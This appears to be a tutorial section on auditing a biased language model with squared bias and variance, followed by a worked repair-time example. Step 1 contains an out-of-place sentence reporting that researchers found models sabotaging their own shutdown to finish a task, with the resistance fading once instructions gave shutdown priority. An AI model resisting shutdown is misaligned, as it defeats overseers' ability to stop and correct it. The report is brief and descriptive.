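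### An audit of a skewed model

A developer can check a skewed language model in five steps:

1. **Name the intended target for each question**, and make sure the question has only one reasonable reading. Graham and colleagues describe models that sabotaged their own shutdown in order to finish a task. The resistance largely disappeared once the instructions stated that shutdown took priority. If people disagree about the target, calculate the bias for each candidate. The variance is the same for all of them.
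2. **Ask each question at least 30 times** in separate conversations, with the settings that real users will have. Repeat some questions in different words, since a model may be consistent for one wording and change its answer for another.
3. **Calculate squared bias and variance for each question before averaging.** Otherwise a slant to the left on one question can hide a slant to the right on the next. With 30 answers, also subtract a thirtieth of the variance from the squared bias, to correct for the limited number of samples.
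4. **Do the same with the unskewed model.** Count the answers that the skew corrects and the answers that it spoils, as *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) does for methods that overrule a majority vote. To find out whether the skew also reduces variance between training samples, retrain both versions several times.
5. **Compare the two models as people will use them**, including any averaging and the full length of the task.

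Suppose a garage audits a language model that estimates repair times in hours, and gets these results:

| Model | Squared bias | Variance | Error of one answer | Error of the average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the skew | 1 | 9 | 10 | 2.8 |
| With the skew | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4.4 |

The skew reduces the error if the garage uses a single answer for each repair, but the unskewed model is more accurate if the garage averages three or more answers.
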